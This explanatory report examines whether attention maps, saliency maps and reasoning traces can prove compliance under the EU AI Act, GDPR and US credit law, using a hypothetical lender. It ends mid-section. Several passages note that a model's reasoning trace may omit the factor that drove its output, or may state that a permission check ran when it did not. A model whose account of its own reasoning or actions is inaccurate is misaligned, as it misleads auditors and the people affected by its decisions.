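# Reasoning Traces, Saliency Maps and Attention Maps as Compliance Evidence

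## What companies submit and what auditors need from it

Companies that use artificial intelligence to grant loans, screen job applicants or support medical diagnoses often have to show others that the system is lawful and safe. Much of what they submit is ordinary paperwork, such as test results, data descriptions and instructions for use, but some of it is presented as showing how the model arrived at a particular output. An *attention map* shows the weights that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, uses to mix information from different parts of its input. A *saliency map* scores each word, pixel or data field by how much it mattered to the output. A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model writes before its final answer. Any of these becomes an *exhibit* when a company, the *submitter*, offers it as evidence of compliance.

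An *auditor* here is anyone who has to judge the exhibit, which covers several jobs. The EU AI Act gives a role to notified bodies, organizations that an EU state designates to assess AI systems, and to market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes two more groups inside banks: validators, who should be independent of the developers, and internal audit, which checks that the validation process works. Outside evaluators may do similar work. According to the paper, validators and regulators mostly care how a model behaves in general, while a customer wants the reasons for one decision. An attention map or a reasoning trace comes from a single run of the model, so it suits the customer's question better than the auditor's.

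A hypothetical lender in the EU uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. The application form has a line for nationality. To support its claim that nationality does not influence the result, the lender sends the auditor attention maps, saliency maps and reasoning traces for 50 files that its own staff selected. In file 17, the applicant wants to borrow €15,000, missed two card payments last year and is a citizen of Ghana. The model recommended refusal. In all three exhibits for this file, the missed payments stand out and nationality barely appears.

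### How each exhibit comes about

The attention map for file 17 looks like the application form with a highlighter drawn over it: dark shading on "missed payment", almost none on "Ghana". The shading comes from arithmetic inside the model. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. From each token's list it computes three new lists, the query, the key and the value. To update token i, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token j within its reach, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

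weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

result(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × vⱼ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of the query and key. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map shows these weights but not the values, even though a token with a small weight and large values can change the result more than one with a large weight and values near zero. The weights are also never negative, so a dark patch looks the same whether the word pushed the result towards approval or refusal.

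A transformer repeats this calculation in many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 grids of weights for one file, and somebody has to pick one or average them to produce a single attention map. After the first layer, each position holds information from other positions, so shading on one word may reflect content that came from another. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that the weights do not directly determine the output, but argue that they can still improve other explanation methods.

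A saliency map is often a bar chart. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues built a small credit model and explained one loan to which it gave an 82% probability of going bad. Their chart showed a low checking-account balance and the applicant's young age as the main factors pushing towards "bad", and used another color for features that pushed the other way.

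Several methods can calculate such scores. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the output would change if each input number changed slightly. Perturbation-based methods hide or alter parts of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the complex model's outputs and report which features matter in the simple one. LIME, a widely used example, fits a linear model to the outputs for many slightly altered copies of one input. SHAP, often grouped with LIME, uses a rule from game theory to credit each feature with its average contribution when added to different combinations of the others.

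When a chart is built from a surrogate, its bars describe the surrogate rather than the real model. According to the newsletter essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a standard LIME chart does not show how far the surrogate departs from the real model, and a straight-line surrogate can miss a factor that matters only in combination with others. If the lender's model penalized applicants for their nationality only when they had also changed jobs recently, a chart for file 17 could show a nationality bar close to zero.

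The third exhibit, the reasoning trace, reads like a loan officer's memo. For file 17 it might contain the applicant's income, a calculation of the monthly installment, the two missed payments and the conclusion that the risk is too high. A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software randomly draws one, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the trace, unlike a saliency map, helps produce the answer. But the application also stays in the input, and the nationality line can affect the recommendation even if it doesn't appear in the trace. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that the output may vary even when the input stays the same. The trace in the folder is therefore one of many that the model could have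 written for that applicant.

### Who offers such exhibits

The AI Act offers little technical guidance on how to make a model explainable (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025), and vendors have been quick to suggest answers. Aleph Alpha (2023), a German start-up, announced a function that shows which passages in a source caused or contradict its language model's answer. The company presented this as a step towards what the AI Act, then still a draft, would probably require, and named banking among the uses. The underlying method, *AtMan* (short for "attention manipulation"), alters the attention weights and measures how the probability of the output changes. This makes it a perturbation-based saliency method, and it does not produce an attention map in the sense used above. An auditor should ask what the software computed before relying on the label.

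Companies have also marketed reasoning traces as compliance evidence. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025), which announced the French company's first reasoning model, promised customers in law, finance, health care and government "traceable reasoning that meets compliance requirements". The announcement gives scores on a mathematics competition but no measurement of how accurately the traces reflect what produced the answers. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted the same passage and read it as an attempt to make visible traces attractive to business clients. Hain (2025), in *Interpretable Reasoning as a Regulatory Requirement*, a marketing article for the data company Sapien, calls each trace an entry in a "ledger of accountability". Hain also recommends changing protected characteristics in the input and recording whether the output changes, which would give an auditor far more information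 about discrimination than the trace would.

The closest real example to the lender's maps comes from the US bank Capital One, though its model chooses advertisements and offers and has no part in loan decisions. In *FinTRec*, Katariya, Varma and colleagues (2025) average the attention weights across heads and layers to score each of a customer's past visits. They also use a second method that combines attention with gradients. They describe this kind of interpretability as essential for complying with fair-lending law, and they had already used the scores in an initial regulatory analysis. In support, they report that models trained on only the one or two top-scoring visits performed almost as well as the full model, so a few visits contain most of the predictive information. The test did not address whether the scores would expose a model that relied on a customer's ethnicity.

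It is hard to tell how common this is. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. While 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, only 8.8% (three people) named regulatory compliance as a goal. Most gave reasons such as understanding data, building trust or debugging. If this small sample is any guide, many of the tools submitted as compliance evidence were first adopted for another purpose.

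### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects what produced the model's output, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. The exhibits for file 17 are plausible because a loan officer would expect to see the missed payments, but they would be just as plausible if the nationality line had changed the result. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. A map that highlighted the version number in the corner of the form would look absurd, but it could be accurate if one branch with many defaults had used an old form and the model had learned the pattern in training.

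In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) split faithfulness into three parts that an auditor can ask about separately. A faithful explanation names only factors that influence the output, omits only irrelevant factors, and covers the model's full rationale. They add that an explanation that correctly shows a model is discriminatory is still faithful. A company with a biased model therefore takes a greater risk by submitting a faithful explanation than by submitting one that is merely plausible.

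Checking whether an explanation is plausible is much easier than checking whether it is faithful, and people often do it instead. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge. This comparison is a good measure of whether experts will believe an explanation, but it is poor evidence that the model works as they suppose. Another 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. This is a serious gap for compliance work. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) starts from the premise that compliance users want the true reason for a decision, and it advises extreme caution with techniques that cannot readily supply it.

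*Follow the Norm* (2026) dissents, arguing that accountability has always rested on the explanation an actor gives to those who judge it, not on unobservable inner processes. On this view, even a rationale the model writes after its answer is useful audit evidence, because it reveals the model's priorities. The argument works for some questions. If the lender's traces cited Ghanaian citizenship as a reason for refusal, the lender would have a problem regardless of the underlying computation. But the lender's claim is about what influenced the recommendation, and acceptable stated reasons are not enough to support it.

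### What the exhibit is supposed to prove

A submitter may offer the same exhibit in support of very different claims. In the lender's case they would be:

- An event happened: the model received the whole form, including the payment history.
- A factor influenced an output: the missed payments contributed to the refusal of file 17.
- A factor did not influence an output: nationality made no difference.
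- The system as a whole complies with the law.

Exhibits are most reliable as evidence of events inside the model's own run. If the attention map for file 17 is genuine and has a cell for the word "Ghana", it is solid evidence that the model received that word. That would cast doubt on a lender's claim that it strips nationality from the files. Exhibits are weaker evidence of events elsewhere in the software. *Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log* (Pan, 2026) describes an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, whose trace includes a statement that it checked a user's permission before acting. The trace shows that the model wrote that statement, but an auditor would need the permission system's own log to confirm that the check ran.

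The missed payments influenced the model if, given the same application without them, it would have recommended approval or given refusal a much lower probability. The direct way to check this is a *counterfactual test*, which involves changing one thing in the input, running the model again and measuring how its output changes. Some perturbation-based saliency maps rest on roughly this kind of comparison. An attention map involves no such comparison, and a trace offers only a written account.

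The lender's claim that nationality had no influence is even harder to support, because it depends on everything the exhibit leaves out. A chart of the ten highest scores omits all the lower ones. A trace may omit a factor for many reasons besides irrelevance. Nationality can also affect the result through other information, such as place of birth, the language of a bank statement or regular transfers to relatives abroad. Damen and colleagues say of their own credit model that deleting the field for sex would not by itself make it fair, since other variables can stand in for sex. The auditor therefore first has to ask what the lender means. It may mean that the nationality line has no effect, or that applicants with equal finances get equal treatment regardless of nationality. Pale shading on the word "Ghana" is at most evidence for the first claim.

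Pictures of single decisions provide little evidence about whether the whole system complies. Damen and colleagues want internal auditors to use explanation tools, but warn that having such tools does not amount to meeting the AI Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight. Sovrano and colleagues score explanation methods against articles of the Act, and caution that their scores do not prove legal compliance.

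*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes an audit of a fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day, in which the auditors pointed to one denied transaction and asked why it had been denied. The paper proposes scoring the explanation of each decision in a sample and reporting the share that falls below a threshold, which was 23% on the day of that audit. The score combines how much of the prediction the top features account for, whether SHAP and LIME rank the features alike, and whether similar cases get similar explanations over time. A lender whose model marked down every foreign applicant could do very well on all three measures, because the discrimination would be simple to explain and both methods would detect it consistently from month to month.

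*AS 1105*, the financial audit evidence standard of the PCAOB (the US board that oversees company auditors), defines evidence as *sufficient* when there is enough of it for the risk at hand and *appropriate* when it is relevant and reliable. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If the lender sent maps and traces for 5,000 files instead of 50, the auditor would still doubt whether any of them reflect what the model does with nationality. Fifty pairs of applications, identical except for the nationality line and submitted with the model's recommendation for each application, would be much less to read and would at least be relevant to the claim.

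## What the EU AI Act asks the evidence to show

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) attaches most of its requirements to high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. It divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has one developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that builds a system to read loan applications using a purchased language model, then uses it on its own customers, is both. It therefore has to document the system for the authorities as its provider and explain refusals to applicants as its deployer.

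The lender could put its maps and traces in that documentation, but no article of the Act requires any of them. In the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the provisions on documentation, logs, transparency, oversight, accuracy and explanation do not name SHAP, LIME, saliency maps, attention maps or reasoning traces. They also set no minimum for how faithful an explanation must be. Most of these provisions describe what somebody must be able to know or do, and the auditor has to judge whether an exhibit helps with that.

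### When the duties begin

Most of the duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

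The high-risk rules also exempt any system that a private company put into service before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that started using its application reader in November 2027 and then left the design alone could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. Replacing the language model with a newer one could well count as a significant change, though the Omnibus does not address that case. An auditor should find out early when the system first went into use and which model it used then.

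It is less clear when people can use Article 86, which gives them a right to an explanation. The article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply in December 2027. The Omnibus contains no rule for the interval, and it is uncertain whether the applicant in file 17 could already rely on the article.

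### Technical documentation and accuracy

A submitter would normally put an exhibit in the technical documentation. Under Article 11, in the wording of the Omnibus, the provider must draw up this documentation so as to "demonstrate" that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and must give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The entries most relevant to exhibits are:

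- the system's general logic, what it optimizes for and "the relevance of the different parameters" (point 2(b));
- an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need in order to interpret outputs (point 2(e));
- the testing procedures, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed (point 2(g));
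- the system's limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups and foreseeable sources of discrimination (point 3).

The lender's maps fit best under point 2(e), as samples of a tool that its loan officers use. Its claim about nationality belongs under point 2(g), which calls for metrics and signed test reports, and fifty pictures selected by the lender's own staff are neither. A suitable metric might be the share of recommendations that change when only the nationality line changes, or the difference in approval rates between citizens and foreigners with similar finances. The annex sets no acceptable value for either.

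Point 4 of the annex also requires the provider to describe why its metrics are appropriate, which gives the auditor a useful way to object. Suppose the lender reported the average attention weight on the nationality line as its measure of discrimination. It would have to explain why a low weight means that the line has little effect on the recommendation, and that does not follow from how attention weights are calculated.

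The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias and to document discriminatory effects. None of these provisions requires the lender to prove that nationality has no influence at all, and the bans on discrimination are mostly in other laws. An auditor should therefore separate the finding that the lender failed to measure an effect, which is a gap in its AI Act documentation, from the finding that the effect is unlawful.

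To learn whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group, the lender may need to record applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added and which already applies, permits this for bias detection where synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. The lender must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to them. That restriction could make it hard for an outside evaluator to repeat the lender's test.

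Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It concerns the quality of the outputs, such as how often applicants the model rated as safe go on to default. Reasoning traces, saliency maps and attention maps bear on this only indirectly. A sensible reasoning trace gives no information about the default rate, but a saliency map that highlighted the version number of the application form would be a warning that the model might fail when the lender redesigned the form.

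### Event logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring once the system is in use, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must record the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

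Article 12 does not mention reasoning. A log entry showing that a certain version of the model processed file 17 at 10:42 and recommended refusal clearly records an event. It is much less clear that the text the model wrote before that recommendation is an event the lender must log. A lender may have good reasons to store its traces, but Article 12, on its plain wording, does not require it. Nor would storing them satisfy the article if the log lacked the model version or the time.

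*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the duty more broadly. It argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in oversight. On this view, the lender should probably record whether a loan officer opened file 17, what the officer saw and whether the officer considered overruling the model. Even this broader reading mainly concerns what passed between people and the system, which a reasoning trace does not record.

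Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so an auditor who comes later may find the logs gone. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires.

### Transparency and human oversight

Under Article 13, the provider owes deployers a system transparent enough for them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the lender's system produces maps, the instructions must therefore describe that function. The phrase "where applicable" suggests that a system without such a function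 can still comply, provided that deployers can interpret its output another way.

The requirement that instructions be correct may be the most useful part of the article for an auditor. Suppose the lender's instructions to loan officers state that dark shading marks the reasons for a refusal. If testing shows that the shading poorly predicts which inputs change the recommendation, the instructions are wrong, even if the model is accurate and fair. The Act sets no general threshold for faithfulness, but any specific claim a provider makes about its maps must be correct.

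Article 14 comes closest to mentioning these kinds of evidence. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to notice anomalies, remain aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article requires that overseers have these abilities and mentions interpretation tools only as an example.

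The best evidence for that would come from testing the loan officers. The lender could plant some wrong recommendations among real ones and count how many its officers catch with and without the maps. If they caught fewer with the maps, the maps would be evidence against the lender. The exhibits in the folder show only that the officers had material to review.

### Explanations for the person affected

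Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan could meet these conditions. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so data protection law may affect whether a person can rely on it.

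The lender's reasoning trace for file 17 covers only part of what the applicant can ask for. The applicant is also entitled to know what part the system played in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer reviewed its recommendation and how much the recommendation counted. That information isn't in the trace or in any other exhibit from inside the model.

The Act does not define "meaningful". The European consumer organization BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. By that test, a trace that listed the missed payments would be inadequate if nationality had changed the result, because the applicant would spend the appeal arguing about those payments. No court has to follow an advocacy group's position, but this one gives a practical reason why an explanation for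 a customer should be faithful as well as clear.

### Who checks the file

No outside body has to examine the lender's documentation before the system goes into use. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, carry out the conformity assessment themselves under Annex VI. They check their own quality management system, compare their technical documentation with the Act's requirements and verify that the development process matches the documentation. If the lender's staff wrongly believe that pale shading on the word "Ghana" proves that nationality had no effect, nobody outside the lender is required to check that conclusion at this stage.

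Notified bodies have a much narrower role. Among Annex III systems, they currently assess only biometric ones, as the Omnibus confirms. The provider of a biometric system may choose self-assessment if it has fully applied harmonized standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system under Annex VII. Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own safety laws. Where those laws involve a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements and can use the Annex VII powers over documents, tests and models. Notified bodies under these product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

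The lender's first outside auditor will probably be its financial supervisor. Article 74 makes the authority that supervises a financial institution the market surveillance authority for the AI that the institution uses in direct connection with its financial services, though a member state may choose another authority. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also obtain documentation from the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish an infringement, these bodies can ask the authority to organize a technical test of the system.

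### How an auditor gains access

A notified body that doubts an exhibit does not have to accept it or reject it on sight. Annex VII (points 4.3 to 4.5) provides for increasing access:

1. The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
2. The notified body may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests.
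3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
4. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the notified body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets continue to apply.

This order makes some kinds of evidence much easier to check than others. A counterfactual test of a biometric or medical system needs only a working copy and a changed input, so the notified body can require the provider to run one at the second step or run it itself at the third. The notified body needs the model's parameters to recompute an attention map independently, and it can demand them only at the last step, so it may be unable to verify a provider's attention maps until it has tried everything else. If the evidence does not establish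 conformity, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons.

Market surveillance authorities, including the lender's supervisor, follow different rules. Article 21 requires a provider to answer a reasoned request with the information and documents that demonstrate conformity, and to give access to the logs it controls. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and the data sets used in development that it needs for its work. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

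The term "source code" fits language models badly, because the program that runs such a model can be short and similar across companies, while the model's behavior depends on billions of trained parameters. Annex VII expressly covers parameters, but the rule on source code in Article 74 does not. An authority might therefore have to obtain the parameters through its wider powers under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. That law lets authorities demand technical information, inspect premises unannounced and acquire samples of a product, if necessary under a cover identity. Article 74 allows authorities to inspect and take samples remotely. A supervisor could plausibly use these powers to send test applications through the lender's system and see whether nationality changes the result, without needing the lender's maps or the model's parameters.

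The lender may not hold all the evidence, because another company developed its language model. Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide, so that the lender can meet its obligations. Breaches now carry fines. If the supervisor still cannot complete its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

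The AI Office also has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Systems that financial institutions provide for their own services are an exception, so the national authority still supervises the lender. If the lender had instead bought a finished credit tool from the model's developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national authority would supervise the lender.

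Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and some additional ones. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, or to retain data that may be necessary for an assessment. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. It can order access without exhausting other means first, although the two conditions for source code still apply. The article does not prescribe the form of an explanation, so officials who receive a heat map can still ask for test results.

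Misleading an auditor can be an offence. Article 99(5) provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving a notified body or national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Because the rule refers to replies, a folder of maps that the lender volunteers may fall outside it. If the supervisor asks in writing how the lender tested for the influence of nationality, and the lender sends only the favorable maps, the reply could fall within it. An auditor who wants to hold the lender accountable for its answer should therefore ask formally.

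### Unfinished standards and a Spanish guide

Harmonized standards are supposed to turn the Act's broad wording into technical specifications. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them at the Commission's request, on subjects including logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which the European Commission says puts the burden of disproving conformity on public authorities. As of May 2026, the Commission expected the first standards to appear that year and planned to review them before any were listed. Until a provider can apply a listed standard, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail how it meets each requirement.

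Logging is one of the subjects on which drafting has advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also known as prEN 18229-1, went out for enquiry in May 2026, the stage when national standards bodies review and comment on a draft. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that had reached its final draft. In June, Smith (2026) pointed out in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was finished. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

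The European draft groups the events to log by purpose: analyzing hazardous situations, detecting possible substantial modifications, monitoring a system on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. None of its headings mentions reasoning or explanations. The draft may still contain a clause requiring some systems to record their traces, and its wording can still change. For now, a submitter cannot cite Article 12 or the draft's structure as proof that a log must contain reasoning.

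The draft once had a wider scope. The Spanish AI regulator AESIA (2025) cited it in December 2025 as "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight", but the May 2026 version covers only logging. Transparency and oversight, the two subjects most relevant to exhibits, now need a separate part.

AESIA cited the draft in its transparency guide, which is non-binding and meant to help companies until the standards are available. The guide's introduction refers to "explainability techniques" in general, and neither it nor the guide's summary of Article 13 names SHAP, saliency maps or attention. The guide's practical measures include favoring causes over correlations and using counterfactuals. It also states that people should know how a decision about them could have been different if some of the information had changed.

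This advice points the lender towards a different kind of evidence, such as a statement to the applicant in file 17 that the system would have recommended approval without the two missed card payments. The lender or an auditor can test that statement by running the model on the altered file. AESIA's guide defines transparency as being "fully interpretable and understandable", while Article 13 requires only sufficient transparency, so a lender that falls short of the guide's definition has not necessarily broken the law.

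### Scoring explanation methods against the articles

The Act sets no threshold and no standard is finished, so Sovrano and colleagues tried to derive more precise requirements from the legal text. They took more than 100 explanation methods from 30 surveys and kept the ten that appeared in at least ten of the surveys. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as naming only real influences, staying stable under small changes and being short. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature.

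A legal expert in the team judged which properties each provision demands. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The calculation has two steps:

category score = Σ (weight × mark ÷ 5) / Σ weight

total score = average of the required category scores

A method counts only if it suits the provision. LIME, which explains single predictions, is excluded for technical documentation because the researchers read Article 11 as requiring an account of the whole model. For Article 86, SHAP scores 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, which gives a total of 0.80. LIME would score 0.40 by the same formula. The three highest totals for each set of provisions are:

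| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors produces short if-then rules for a single prediction. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build rules that describe the model, and partial dependence plots (PDP) show how the average output changes with one feature.

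The ranking is a reasonable starting point for choosing a tool, but it is weak evidence about a particular system. Sovrano and colleagues do not treat the totals as proof of compliance, because the totals rest on qualitative judgments and assume careful implementation. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the ranking stayed the same, but they did not report a similar check on the marks from 1 to 5, which are at least as open to dispute. They also interpret the law when they treat faithfulness as mandatory under all the provisions they examined, since the articles never use the word.

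SHAP's top scores for faithfulness apply to exact values, and approximations can be less faithful, according to the paper. An exact calculation generally has to consider every combination of features, and a form with 20 fields has more than a million. For a language model that reads hundreds of words, the lender's software would have to approximate. The ten methods scored in the study do not include attention maps or reasoning traces, which are two of the lender's three exhibits.

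## What other laws and audit standards ask for

The EU lender also has to follow data protection law, which already gives applicants a right to an explanation, while most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. If it also lent in the United States or Britain, it would have to follow further rules on refusing credit and checking models. Explanations that applicants have a right to under EU or US law must be accurate. Bank supervisors care more about how well the model performs, and audit standards deal more with where the evidence came from.

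### Data protection and the right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organization for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The leading ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that this account was wrong, because the score the agency disclosed showed very good credit standing.

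The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A plausible account of what a credit agency would normally consider does not meet that test. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it disclosed, CK could also ask how the agency had reached that assessment.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible as well as true. The Court ruled that providing a complex formula or describing every step of the process is not enough. The lender could hardly meet this standard by giving the applicant in file 17 a set of 1,024 grids of attention weights, and a reasoning trace of several pages might fail for the same reason. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a simpler explanation that told CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

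The counterfactual statements that AESIA's guide favors would fit this description. But if the lender tells the applicant in file 17 that the system would have recommended approval without the missed payments, that could be true and still misleading, because the system might also have recommended approval if the nationality line had read "Austria". So it is worth asking the lender which other fields it varied and what the system recommended each time.

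CK also wanted to verify the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor and the intervals it used. The expert also asked for a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check for consistency. The Court of Justice did not make this list a general requirement. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An applicant has a right to a true explanation but may have to rely on the authority or court to check it.

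The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the lender may object that a loan officer makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox points to an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), in which the same court treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. This lender produces its own recommendations rather than receiving a score from another company, but a court could reason similarly if the loan officers almost always follow them. The share of recommendations that officers overrule would therefore be useful evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids part of the problem because it also covers decisions that a person bases on a system's output.

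### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses credit to state the specific, principal reasons or to tell applicants that they can request them. A creditor cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lawful notice can be very short.

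The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied this duty to AI in two circulars. The press release for the first (CFPB, 2022) states that creditors must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. The circular itself, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), states in a footnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) concludes that a creditor may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample form if those reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why it refused the applicant.

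The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. This removed the agency's advice on how to read the law, including the warning about approximations, but did not repeal the statute or Regulation B. The circulars are no longer current authority, but their withdrawal does not permit submitters to give inaccurate reasons. It may well make federal enforcement less likely, though applicants can still sue.

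Suppose the lender had refused the applicant in file 17 in the United States, and the reason in its notice, "two missed card payments in the past year", was copied from the reasoning trace. An auditor removes the missed payments and reruns the file, and the model still recommends refusal. The auditor then restores the missed payments and changes only the nationality line, and the model recommends approval. The notice cited a real fact about the applicant, but that fact made no difference to the recommendation. If the lender simply followed the recommendation, the notice could itself breach Regulation B.

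The lender might also have discriminated, which is a separate breach. US law bars creditors from refusing people because they come from a particular country, but lets them consider immigration status. Changing "Ghana" to "Canada" while keeping the applicant's residence status the same would help show which of the two affected the decision.

The notice could be unlawful even if the model ignored nationality. If the real reason was a short employment history, the applicant would have received a false reason for a legal refusal. The auditor has to check something different when a loan officer makes the decision by judgment, because the commentary then ties the stated reasons to the factors the officer actually reviewed. The lender would need a record of what the officer considered, and a trace the officer never opened would not provide one.

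### Validating models in banks

For 15 years, US banks validated their models under the supervisory letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other banking agencies issued the same text, including the OCC, which published it as *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its own earlier guidance.

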